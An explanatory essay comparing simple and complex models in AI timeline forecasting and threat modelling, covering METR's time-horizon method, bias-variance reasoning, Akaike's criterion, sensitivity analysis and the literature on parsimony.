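# Simple and complex models in AI forecasting and threat modelling

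## What forecasting models and threat models are, and when one is useful

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate when AI systems will reach particular abilities and how fast those abilities will grow. Threat modelling is the attempt to work out how someone or something could cause a harm. People in both fields build models: simplified descriptions of part of the world, which let them reason from what they know to what they do not. (AI researchers also use the word "model" for systems such as GPT-4, which is a separate sense.)

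In December 2025 the forecasting group AI Futures (2025) published a model of when AI will reach milestones such as the automated coder, an AI system able to do all the coding work of an AI developer. The model has 33 parameters, which are numbers someone must set before it gives an answer. Two months later Thomas Kwa of METR, a Berkeley non-profit that measures AI abilities, published a version with eight parameters in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Both models concern when AI will automate AI research. The larger one can include factors that the smaller one leaves out, but the smaller one is easier to follow and has fewer numbers to get wrong. Which one to trust depends on what a person means by "complex" and what they want the model for.

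### The parts of a model

Suppose a forecaster claims that AI systems can now handle software tasks that take a person an hour, and that this length doubles every seven months. The starting length and the doubling time are the parameters. The exponential curve is the functional form, the type of curve or equation that the forecaster assumes. Changing the form can alter a forecast more than changing the parameters. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so if only early data is available, tiny differences in it would produce very different estimates of where the S-curve levels off. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-curve to AI progress.

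The seven-month forecast is a trend model, which extends a measured series forward without representing its causes. A structural model represents the causes and how they interact. In Kwa's eight-parameter model, human labour and computing power together produce better algorithms. These raise effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can take over more research tasks, and people can concentrate on the rest. Both types of model have omitted factors, which affect the outcome but are not included in the model. For example, a chip shortage would slow the seven-month doubling, but the forecast does not include chip supply.

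A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. For example, a criminal group without a good programmer might obtain a capable AI system, bypass its safeguards, use it to find a weakness in a hospital's network, and lock the hospital's files for ransom. Many threat models contain no numbers, but an analyst can add them, such as a probability for each step or an estimate of uplift, which is how much more the group achieves with AI help than without it.

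### How METR measures a time horizon

Much recent forecasting starts from one measurement, the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measurement.

The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine-learning research. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing stock trades run about 30 times faster takes eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They had no human timings for 21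 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

AI systems then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers scored every attempt as a success or a failure. Success rates fall as tasks get longer. For each AI system the researchers fitted a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape, to that decline:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are parameters fitted to the data. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8, which with natural logarithms is h · 4^(−1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones; a fivefold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.86.

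The 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements, because two numbers determine the whole curve. METR (2026) points out that an AI system's 80% horizon can fall when the system improves on very long tasks, because the curve flattens to fit the new successes.

Finally, to estimate the trend, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. On that line, the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

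A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not, as people often assume, how long the AI system works alone. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a system with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. When METR applied the method to using a computer by sight, they were 40 to 100 times shorter.

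Individual time horizon estimates are imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and since May 2026 it has marked estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The slope of the trend is more certain than any single estimate, because an unusually hard or easy batch of tasks shifts the estimates for all the AI systems in the same direction.

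### What makes a model complex

The obvious measure of a model's complexity is its number of parameters. METR's original method uses two for each AI system, or 52 for the 26 systems that Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They compared it with a version, first tried at METR, that gives each system its own horizon but uses one steepness for all of them, for a total of 27 parameters. They fitted both versions to some of the tasks and scored them on the rest. The 27-parameter version did better on 11 of 12 scores.

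A model's parameter count is a poor measure of its flexibility, the range of shapes that its curve can take. In METR's curves, difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let that line bend, using one bendable curve for all 26 systems, which added a handful of parameters. Their estimates beat the 27-parameter version on all 12 scores. METR had earlier tried a separate bendable curve for each system and saw no such gain. So on the same data, cutting parameters helped, and so did making the curve more flexible, as long as all the AI systems shared it.

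The extra flexibility also changed what the results mean. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks across that range are about equally hard for AI systems. A rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look identical on METR's chart.

A model may also have many parameters but only a few that matter. Forecasters check for this with a sensitivity analysis, varying the inputs to see which ones change the output. A model's effective dimension is roughly the number of parameters and interactions that drive its output. Kwa found that two of his model's eight parameters did most to delay the forecast date. In the 33-parameter model, changing a single parameter, which governs how sharply time-horizon growth speeds up, can move the forecast date for the automated coder from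 2028 to 2050.

The source of a model's numbers also matters. METR fits h and β to recorded successes and failures. Kwa set his eight parameters by judgement, and calls the assumptions behind them "basically educated guesses" taken from other models and from asking around. For instance, he put the share of AI research tasks that AI could automate in January 2026 at between 25% and 50%. Scarce data limit how many parameters anyone can fit, and METR explains in its note that its tasks would support only a couple more per curve. A forecaster who sets parameters by judgement has no comparable limit and can make the range around each one as wide or narrow as they choose, so a long list of such parameters can look better supported than it is.

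### What "useful" can mean

Forecasts are useful in the simplest sense if, on average, they come close to what happens. Calibration is how well a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often events occur. About three in ten of the events given a 30% chance should occur. A forecaster who gives each of ten milestones a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated if three of them occur, even though the forecasts didn't indicate which three were more likely.

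Other people may want a model that helps them understand causes, or one that outsiders can check by tracing how it reaches its answer and comparing that answer with results. Checking is hard in this field. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the field lacks both independent validation of its influential models and the resolved forecasts needed to judge calibration.

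Models can also be judged by whether they help someone make a decision. Sarma and colleagues note that an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability; they pick contingencies that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. Most threat models are useful in the same way. The ransom example above could be useful even if nobody can estimate how likely the attack is, provided it shows the hospital where to block it.

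Adding detail to a forecast makes it less likely to be right. Eli Lifland, one of the team behind AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, acknowledged this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but said he thinks there is value in working through specific hypotheses even when any particular one is unlikely.

The statistician Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) draws a related distinction between explanatory modelling, which uses statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling, which uses a model to predict new observations. She treats the two as separate dimensions, so a model can score high or low on either. Ptolemaic astronomy, for example, predicted well enough that sailors navigated by it long after astronomers had shown its account of the heavens to be wrong. Darwin's theory of evolution explains a great deal,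 but Shmueli counts it among the theories whose predictive accuracy nobody can test.

She goes further in her appendix, showing that a model that omits a real cause can predict better than the true model. In an invented example, an AI system's score on a test depends on its training compute and the quality of its training data, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. One extra unit of data quality adds 1 point to the score. A forecaster has 20 systems to learn from, and their data quality varies by about one unit in ways unrelated to compute.

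Under the rule that Shmueli reports, omitting one cause improves predictions when the noise variance is larger than the cause's squared effect multiplied by its total independent variation. Here the noise variance is 5² = 25 and the product is 1² × 20 = 20, so the forecaster should expect better predictions from compute alone. With 30 systems, the product rises to 30 and the fuller model predicts better.

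Suppose a developer wants to know whether to spend money on better data. The compute-only model cannot help answer that question, even though it is the more accurate of the two with 20 systems.

### Levins's trade-off

The biologist Richard Levins described a wider version of this conflict decades earlier, in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He estimated that representing an ecosystem faithfully would take perhaps 100 simultaneous equations with hundreds of parameters, and he thought the attempt hopeless. Some of the parameters would each take a lifetime to measure, the computers of the day could not solve the equations, and any solution would be an expression too complicated to mean anything to a reader.

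Modellers have to simplify, and Levins argued that they cannot maximise generality, realism and precision together. Fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured the few things that mattered to one species over a short period and got precise, testable predictions for that case. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism, writing simple, general equations and hoping the errors would cancel out. Levins preferred to give up precision. He specified only whether a curve rises or falls, and used that to work out which of two quantities would be larger.

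METR's trend line gives exact numbers for one family of tasks, which is roughly the approach Levins attributed to fishery biologists, who gave up generality for precision and realism. Levins himself preferred to give up precision, and a threat model without probabilities is closer to his approach.

Philosophers have disputed whether the trade-off is unavoidable. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued that in some cases the three properties cannot vary independently. Levins replied that he had been describing tendencies among biologists and had never meant the list to be exhaustive. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2022) also rejects Orzack and Sober's objection.

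Levins also proposed a way to deal with simplification, which is to build several models of the same problem, each simplified differently, and put most weight on the conclusions they share. *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006) interprets his whole essay as a justification for this method. Levins used three unlike models to argue that species in uncertain environments evolve to use a broader range of conditions. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies", he wrote. Agreement counts for less when the models are not independent. For example, Kwa based his eight-parameter model on the 33-parameter one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between forecasters who started separately.

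## Why an added parameter can make a forecast worse

Leaving a real cause out of a model can improve its forecasts, according to the rule that Shmueli reports. The imaginary forecaster, who had only 20 AI systems to learn from, predicted their test scores better by ignoring data quality. Adding a factor to a model requires estimating its effect, and that estimate will be partly wrong. The forecast improves only if the error from leaving the factor out is larger than the error from estimating its effect.

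### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose an outcome y is the sum of a systematic part f and random noise ε, which averages zero and has variance σ². A forecaster fits a model to past data and gets a forecast F. If the noise in the past data had been different, the same method would have given a different F. Let m be the average forecast over all the sets of past data that could have arisen. The error then splits into three pieces:

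y − F = ε + (f − m) + (m − F)

To find the expected squared error, square the right-hand side and average it. The products of different pieces average to zero, because ε is unrelated to the noise in the past data, f − m is a fixed number, and m − F averages zero by the definition of m. That leaves:

expected squared error = σ² + (f − m)² + Var(F)

No model can predict the noise, σ². The bias, f − m, is how far the method misses on average. The variance, Var(F), measures how much the forecast depends on the particular noise in the past data. A straight line fitted to a curved trend stays biased however much data the forecaster collects. A very flexible curve has little bias but high variance, because it fits the noise in the past data as if it were part of the trend. This is called overfitting, and it makes predictions of new data worse.

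### When leaving out a real factor helps

The formula gives an exact condition for leaving a factor out. Suppose the factor adds β · g to the outcome, where β is the effect of each unit and g is the amount of the factor in the case to be forecast, minus whatever the other factors in the model already account for. Suppose also that the forecaster's estimate of β is right on average and has standard error s, the typical size of its error.

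Including the factor adds s² · g² to the variance, while omitting it adds β² · g² to the squared bias. Both terms contain g², so omitting the factor gives a smaller expected error whenever the absolute value of β is smaller than s. In the data-quality example, β is 1. The standard error, s, is 5/√20, or about 1.12, with 20 systems and 5/√30, or about 0.91, with 30, so the fuller model has the smaller expected error only with the larger sample.

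Noisy data, small samples and correlation between the factors all raise the standard error, and Shmueli lists all three among the conditions that favour the smaller model. Newer AI systems, for instance, tend to use more training compute, so a forecaster who wants to estimate the separate effects of compute and release date has to rely on the few systems that depart from that pattern. If the correlation between the two is 0.95, each standard error is about 3.2 times what it would be without correlation, and an effect has to be about 3.2 times as large to be worth including.

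### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster has 13 half-yearly measurements of some AI ability, covering six years, on a logarithmic scale where each unit is one doubling. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings, so a typical measurement is off by a factor of about 1.7. The forecaster must decide whether to fit a straight line or add a quadratic term that lets the trend bend.

Measure time t in years from the middle of the period, so that the data run from −3 to 3. The sum of t² over the 13 dates is 45.5 and its average is 3.5. The squared differences between t² and that average add up to 125.125. The standard errors of the two fitted curves at time t are:

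straight line: 0.8 · √(1/13 + t²/45.5)

with quadratic term: 0.8 · √(1/13 + t²/45.5 + (t² − 3.5)²/125.125)

Three years past the last measurement, t is 6. For the line, the terms under the root are 0.077 and 0.791, and the standard error is 0.75 doublings, or a factor of 1.7. The quadratic term adds 8.44 under the root. That raises the standard error to 2.44 doublings, a factor of 5.4. (A new measurement at that date would carry its own noise of 0.8 doublings on top.)

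Half a year past the data, the standard error is 0.47 doublings for the line and 0.78 for the quadratic. The quadratic's error is then 1.7 times the line's, compared with 3.3 times at three years. A forecaster who tested both curves only on the next half-year would see little sign of how much the extra term increases the error later.

These figures include only the variance. If the true trend curves, the line is also biased. If c is the true coefficient on t², the line misses by c · (t² − 3.5) on average, while the quadratic has no bias. The standard error of the estimated coefficient is 0.8/√125.125, or about 0.07 doublings per year squared, so the extra term reduces the typical error only if the true curvature is larger than that. Three years out, with a true curvature of 0.03, the line's typical error is 1.2 doublings, half the quadratic's 2.4. With a curvature of 0.15, the line's typical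 error is 4.9 doublings, about twice the quadratic's.

A curvature of 0.07 means that the growth rate rises by about 0.14 doublings per year every year. For something that doubles every seven months on average, roughly the pace of METR's trend, the doubling time would shorten from a little over nine months to about five and a half within the six years. Modelling this acceleration would not improve the forecast, even though the acceleration would be real and not small.

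The break-even curvature is the same at every distance, because t² − 3.5 multiplies both the bias and the extra error and so cancels, as g did. Choosing the wrong model adds more error at longer distances, because this multiplier rises from 8.75 half a year out to 32.5 three years out.

A forecaster can also keep only part of the term. At exactly the break-even curvature, estimating the curvature and then halving it gives a typical error of 1.8 doublings three years out, compared with 2.4 for either keeping the full estimate or dropping the term. However, the best fraction to keep depends on the true curvature, which the forecaster does not know.

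### Akaike's penalty for each parameter

In practice a forecaster sees only the estimated curvature and how well each curve fits. Fit alone is a poor guide, because an extra parameter can never make the best fit to the same data worse. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a criterion that charges for each one:

AIC = −2 log L + 2P

L is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the observed data are under the fitted model, and P is the number of fitted parameters. The forecaster prefers the model with the lowest AIC.

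Akaike's penalty is needed because we use the same data to fit the model and to judge it, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. *AIC and Cross Entropy* calls this an "optimism gap" and says it widens as parameters are added. If the true trend behind the 13 measurements is straight, the squared errors, in units of σ², add up on average to 11 for the fitted line and 10 for the quadratic, so the quadratic looks better. On 13 new measurements at the same dates, the totals would average 15 and 16, so the quadratic is actually worse. The total rises by 4 for the line, which has two parameters, and by 6 for the quadratic, which has three. That is 2 per parameter, the amount Akaike's penalty adds.

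AIC's penalty for an added parameter is too small when there are few observations. The forecasting text *Selecting predictors* notes that AIC then tends to select too many predictors, and it gives a corrected version that adds 2P(P + 1)/(n − P − 1) for n observations. P is the number of estimated parameters, including the size of the noise, so adding the quadratic term raises it from 3 to 4. For the 13 measurements, the correction raises the penalty for that term from 2 to 4.33. If the estimated noise is 0.8, plain AIC keeps the term when the estimated curvature exceeds about 0.09, and the corrected version keeps it when the curvature exceeds about 0.14. A conventional significance test at the 5% level would require about 0.16.

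All of these thresholds are above the break-even value of 0.07. Some caution makes sense, because the forecaster has only a noisy estimate of the curvature, but a conventional test will often reject a term that would have improved the forecast. In *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018) similarly found that a variable is worth keeping in an economic forecast if its noncentrality, the ratio of its true effect to its standard error, exceeds one. They took this as support for looser tests than economists usually apply.

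Akaike's criterion also assumes that the future will resemble the past. Castle and colleagues note that such criteria are designed for stationary processes, whose statistical behaviour does not change over time, and that forecasters agree much less about the best model when it does. Their threshold of one still held when they allowed for a sudden break, though they warn that an irrelevant variable can do real damage if it is the one that shifts. According to *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, when forecasters have to predict a model's inputs before they can use it, an unforeseen break causes most of the error and the choice of variables makes almost no difference. For example, if someone adds chip exports to a model of AI progress and a government then bans the exports without warning, the model includes the variable that changed but won't forecast any better unless someone predicted the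 ban.

### Parameters set by judgement

Kwa set the eight parameters of his timeline model by judgement rather than fitting them to data, so a criterion like Akaike's doesn't apply. But adding a parameter can still make the forecast worse if the error in estimating it is larger than the error from leaving it out. Suppose chip shortages will delay some AI milestone by one year, and experts' estimates of the delay are right on average but typically miss by two years. A forecaster who ignores shortages will be off by one year because of them, while one who adds an expert's estimate will typically be off by two.

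Leaving a factor out of a model amounts to assuming that it has no effect. A forecaster who omits chip shortages, for example, assumes that they cause no delay, which may be a worse guess than an expert's estimate. When a parameter is fitted to data, the forecaster can compare the estimated effect with its standard error, but when the parameter is set by judgement, the forecaster has to guess the size of the error too.

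Modellers in other fields have the same difficulty. In *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) studied models that nobody has data to fit or check, such as models of how a new epidemic will spread or how much irrigation water the world will need in 2050. They gave each uncertain parameter a range of possible values, ran the model many times with values drawn from those ranges, and asked how much of the spread in the output came from each source.

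Their method, variance decomposition, divides the variance of a model's output into shares. Each parameter has a share that it causes by itself. Each pair has a further share that comes from their interaction, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Triplets and larger groups have shares too, and all the shares add up to one. For a model with three parameters:

S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₂₃ + S₁₂₃ = 1

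Suppose an analyst estimates the share of attempted cyberattacks that succeed. They multiply the share that get past an AI system's safeguards by the share of those that then find a weakness in the target. If the analyst knows nothing about either number, each could lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Each then accounts for 3/7 of the output's variance by itself, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 1/7.

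Now the analyst adds a third parameter, the share of attacks that escape detection, with the same range. The parameters acting separately account for only 73% of the variance, while interactions between pairs account for 24% and the interaction among all three accounts for 3%. The standard deviation rises from 58% of the average with one parameter to 88% with two and 117% with three.

Puy and colleagues measure effective dimension in two ways. The first is the number of influential parameters, meaning those that account for more than 5% of the output's variance when their interactions are included. The second is the number of parameters in the largest interaction needed to account for 99% of the variance. In the cyberattack example, both measures equal 2 when the model has two factors and 3 when it has three. When modellers add influential parameters, a larger share of the variance tends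 to come from interactions, and Puy and colleagues argue that this usually makes the output more uncertain.

To check that the pattern did not depend on particular equations, they generated more than two million artificial models by combining 13 kinds of curve at random. Uncertainty tended to rise with the number of parameters when the larger models also had larger interactions, but not necessarily otherwise. When they kept the number of parameters at 15, uncertainty rose as they switched on larger interactions.

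They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation divided by the average, and a different measure can give a different result. In the cyberattack example, the standard deviation falls from 29 percentage points with one factor to 15 with three, but the average falls faster, from 50% to 12.5%, so the ratio grows.

### Models that grew in stages

Puy and colleagues then examined real models that scientists had extended step by step. One, with ten uncertain parameters, simulates radioactive material leaking from a waste store into a surrounding buffer, then into the rock and finally into drinking water. The number of influential parameters rose from one at the store to two in the buffer, five in the rock and six for the dose people receive. Uncertainty grew at each stage, most of all between the buffer and the rock. Puy and colleagues concluded that regulators would do better to limit the radioactivity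 leaving the buffer than the eventual dose to people, which is extremely hard to predict.

In Puy and colleagues' epidemic models, uncertainty rose less steadily with added detail. The simplest version divided people into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and let immunity fade. A second version added vaccination, and a third added different vaccination strategies. The largest important interaction involved two parameters in the first version, three in the second, and at least four for most of the groups in the third. Yet the first two versions gave almost equally uncertain results. The third was the most uncertain, especially in its later periods, and this blurred the effects of the vaccination programmes it was meant to compare. Puy and colleagues would prefer the second version for someone deciding about vaccination, and the first for someone who only wants to know how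 infections might develop.

A model with k parameters has 2^k − k − 1 possible interactions between them, so the number grows very quickly as parameters are added. Puy and Saltelli (2022) use this formula in *Mind the hubris* to explain why large models are hard to explore. Kwa's eight parameters allow 247 interactions, and the 33 parameters of the AI Futures model allow about 8.6 billion. Most of these interactions will have no noticeable effect. Puy and colleagues found that the irrigation parts of many global water models, despite their many equations, behave much like a straight-line relationship with the area of irrigated land.

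A forecaster still has to find out which interactions matter, and changing one parameter at a time will not reveal them. Puy and Saltelli explain why with geometry. If the possible values of two parameters form a square, the corners outside the largest circle that fits inside it take up 21% of the area. With ten parameters, more than 99% of the space lies outside the corresponding sphere. A forecaster who varies one parameter and holds the rest at their central values never tests the space outside the sphere, where strong interactions tend to show up. Drawing all the parameters at random many times avoids this problem, as long as the model runs quickly enough.

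### Does a narrower range mean a better forecast?

Puy and colleagues measured how widely a model's results spread. They could not measure how far the results were from the truth, because they had chosen models that nobody can check. Someone who prefers larger models can therefore reply that the extra spread reflects uncertainty that was always there and that the small model left out.

Their own irrigation model supports this reply. To estimate how much water a crop needs, a modeller first has to calculate how much evaporates, using one of about 50 equations. Estimates from two of the most common can differ by a factor of two or more. Puy and colleagues added a parameter that picked an equation at random for each run. The number of influential parameters rose only from five to six, but the range of results became much wider than with either equation alone. They concluded that parsimony didn't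 justify using a single equation, because doing so ignores a real disagreement and barely simplifies the model.

Suppose one equation predicts 100 units of water and another predicts 200, each with a standard deviation of 10. A modeller who picks the first equation reports 100 ± 10, while one who gives the two equal weight reports 150 ± 51. The first range is about five times narrower only because it leaves out the uncertainty about which equation is right. If the second equation is right, the true value is about 200, which is ten standard deviations from the first modeller's estimate.

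The argument against adding a parameter to a fitted model is that it can increase error, and the 13 measurements show how large that error can be. For models built on judgement, the evidence from Puy and colleagues is mostly about the width of the range, and a wider range may better reflect the real uncertainty. They call their position "model responsibly" rather than "simple is beautiful". In Stuff's *How a quest for mathematical truth and complex models can lead to* (2022), a popular article on the research, one of the team went further and said that modellers who think added detail brings accuracy should have to prove it. That is reasonable, but the same standard should apply to people who claim that a small model's narrow range is accurate.

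Large models can hide uncertainty too. *A short comment on statistical versus mathematical modelling* (Saltelli, 2019) warns that analysts may be tempted to narrow their input ranges until the output looks acceptable. An input range can also be wrong by accident. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (Saltelli, 2017) describes the model that assessed a planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It had 286 modules, but the others could not correct a wrong assumption about how fast water seeped through the rock. For more than a decade, the modellers assumed a speed of between 0.01 and 1 millimetre a year. In 1996, researchers reported traces of an isotope from nuclear bomb tests, which implied a speed of about 3,000 millimetres a year.

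### O'Neill's conjecture

The ecologist Robert O'Neill suggested that as a model grows, error from omission falls because the model represents more of what matters, while error from uncertain inputs rises because each new parameter adds its own uncertainty to the result. The sum of the two errors is then smallest at some intermediate size. Saltelli thinks a poster of the two error curves should hang in every office where people build models.

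For models fitted to data, this is the trade-off between bias and variance, and forecasters can look for the best model size with Akaike's criterion or by testing on new data. Without such data, they can estimate only one side of the trade-off. Puy and colleagues acknowledge that their method tracks the uncertainty from inputs but cannot measure the error from what the model omits. A modeller can use it to see that the latest addition made the forecast much less precise, but not whether the addition reduced the omission error enough to justify that loss.

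Adding a parameter can also increase the error from omission, even if the parameter is estimated perfectly, because omitted factors may offset each other. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone in 2032 but has left out two factors: AI assistance with research, which will bring it forward by four years, and a shortage of computing power, which will delay it by three. The milestone will arrive in 2031, so the simple forecast is one year off. If the forecaster adds only AI assistance, and estimates its effect perfectly, the forecast moves to 2028 and is three years off.

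The rising curve is not fixed either, as O'Neill himself found. In *Analysis of parameter error in a nonlinear model* (1980), Mankin, O'Neill and Gardner drew the parameters of a small ecological model at random from within about 10% of their expected values. The model had only two variables, but the relative spread of its results could be as much as ten times that of the inputs. When they kept only the runs in which the model behaved acceptably at four points in time, the total error fell, and relationships between the parameters appeared that the separate ranges had not shown. This check reduced the uncertainty from the inputs by ruling out combinations of values, without removing any parameters.

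## Arguments and evidence for and against simple models

The parsimony principle, or Occam's razor, is the rule that we should prefer the simpler of two models that account for the data about equally well. People preferred simple theories for centuries before Akaike worked out how much to penalise a model for each extra parameter. Some defenders of the principle think that simple theories are more likely to be true. Others think that simple models predict better from limited data, or that they are easier for outsiders to check and harder for forecasters to adjust towards an answer they want.

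People also disagree about what makes a model simple. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, distinguish two meanings. A model is parsimonious by constraints if it can fit only a narrow range of data, and parsimonious by components if it has few meaningful parts, such as causes or mechanisms. The two usually go together, because adding a part tends to add an adjustable parameter. But quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and electrons, has many parts and still makes extremely precise predictions, and some equations with a single parameter can fit almost any pattern.

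### Are simple theories more likely to be true?

Copernicus supported his sun-centred astronomy by appealing to the economy of nature, in which one cause has many effects. An argument like this needs a reason to think that the subject is simple. If most compounds do nothing, drug researchers have a reason to start by assuming that an untested compound does nothing. Dubova and colleagues point out that the same assumption would be a poor one for the side effects of aspirin, because we already know that aspirin affects the body. AI progress depends on chips, money, researchers, algorithms and government policy, and nobody has shown that only one or two of these matter.

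There is also a logical problem with treating simpler models as more probable. A straight line is a quadratic with zero curvature, so whenever the line is true, the quadratic is also true. The line therefore cannot be more probable than the quadratic.

A defender of the line could reply by comparing it only with quadratics that curve, and probability theory can then favour the line. Suppose one model gives a probability of 1 to a milestone arriving in 2028, while another gives a probability of 1/10 to each year from 2027 to 2036. If the milestone arrives in 2028, the evidence favours the first model by ten to one. The first model gains this advantage because its prediction was narrow and correct, regardless of how many parts the model has, and it gains nothing if its author picked 2028 after the event.

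The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used Akaike's result to argue, without any claim about nature, that simplicity matters because it helps with prediction, in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories…* (1994). On this view, a forecaster who believes that a trend curves can still be right to extend it as a straight line until there are enough data to estimate the curve well.

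When data are scarce, the advantage of a simple rule can be large. *The bias bias* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2015) describes a test of two ways to tell which of a company's customers are still active. One was a statistical model, the Pareto/NBD, which estimates how often customers buy and how quickly they drop out. The other was a rule managers use, which counts customers as inactive if they have bought nothing for a set period, such as nine months. Researchers fitted the model to 40 weeks of purchases and predicted the next 40. The managers' rule correctly classified 83% of clothing customers, and the model 75%. For airline customers the figures were 77% and 74%, and for music customers both scored 77%.

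The managers had chosen the waiting period from experience, so their rule contained information from outside the 40 weeks. That may be part of why it did so well.

### Are simple models harder to bend?

People can only check a model they understand. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) describes a large firm that paid a vendor a high price for a model of how advertising affected its market share. The vendor ran courses to explain the model, but when consultants interviewed several of the firm's analysts, none could say how it worked.

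People may trust a model more because they can't follow it. In an experiment that Green and Armstrong recount, 200 people with postgraduate degrees read two paper abstracts, one of which included an irrelevant sentence containing an equation. Overall, they judged the abstract with the equation to be better.

Armstrong claimed in Wharton Magazine that complex methods allow a skilled analyst to support any proposal a client wants. For example, if a delay is the product of ten factors, raising each one by 10% makes the delay 2.6 times as long, though each change looks harmless by itself. However, Green and Armstrong give no measurements of how often analysts do this.

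Forecasters can also get the result they want from a simple model by choosing which data to put into it. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, give an example from investing. Between 1965 and 2022, Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway beat the S&P 500 share index by about 10 percentage points a year. Its lead was nearly 16 points a year up to 2002, and after that it did no better than the index. Even an average, which is about as simple as a model can be, can therefore show an advantage of 16 points, 10 points or none, depending on the dates chosen. Anyone who extends an AI trend also has to choose a starting date. But a reader can find that choice and redo the calculation with another date in a few minutes, which is much harder when a model has 33 parameters.

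Experts can also misunderstand simple models. Green and Armstrong report that two researchers asked 90 economists at leading universities to interpret a standard regression summary, and about two-thirds of the answers to the relevant questions were substantively wrong. According to Dubova and colleagues, the regression had only one variable.

So the claim that simple models are easier to check mostly holds up, as long as "simple" means that people can follow the model.

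### Green and Armstrong's review

Green and Armstrong also made the best-known case that simple methods forecast better. They searched for studies that compared simple and complex methods and found 97 comparisons in 32 papers. The simple method did about as well or better in 81 of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average. The difference was similar whether forecasters used judgement, extrapolated past data, modelled causes or combined several forecasts.

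Green and Armstrong call forecasting "simple" when the people who use a forecast can understand how it was made. Users should be able to explain the method, how the model represents what people already know, how its parts are related, and how the forecast would help with a decision. They state explicitly that the number of variables is not a criterion.

One odd result of this is that the review counts a model of US presidential elections with 27 variables among its successes for simplicity. Andreas Graefe collected every variable from nine established models and gave them all equal weight, and his model's errors were 48% smaller than those of the typical model among the nine. His model was the most complex by number of variables, but he didn't estimate a separate weight for each one, which limited how much the model could overfit the small number of past elections.

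When Green and Armstrong asked other forecasters for evidence against their conclusions, most of the studies they received equated complexity with the number of variables, so Green and Armstrong did not count those studies. Brighton and Gigerenzer, who also favour simple methods, treat ease of understanding as separate from flexibility, the property that leads to overfitting. They also disagree with Green and Armstrong about whether averaging several forecasts is a simple method. This matters because averages tend to do well, so the evidence for simplicity would look weaker if averaging counted as complex.

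The review's figure therefore can't show whether an eight-parameter model of AI progress will forecast better than a 33-parameter one. It suggests that forecasters should be wary of methods their readers can't explain, and either model could be one of those.

Green and Armstrong call their estimates crude, and they judged for themselves which methods were complex. How much worse complex methods perform also depends on which ones a study includes. Makridakis, a forecasting researcher, has run a series of competitions since the early 1980s. Green and Armstrong calculate that simple methods' errors were 34% smaller than complex methods' in the first competition, 27% smaller in the second, and less than 1% smaller in the third. They think the gap shrank because competitors had learned which simple methods were hard to beat, and fewer entered the complex methods that had failed badly.

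In *Is there a Golden Rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) object to general rules in favour of simplicity. Their paper was a reply to a companion paper in which Armstrong, Green and Graefe advised forecasters to be conservative. In Fildes and Petropoulos's tests on 998 monthly series from the third competition, a simple method did best overall. It combined exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight, with a trend that fades out. But on stable series, where the ranking of methods changed little over time, the more complex ARIMA method was about 35% more accurate than simpler kinds of smoothing.

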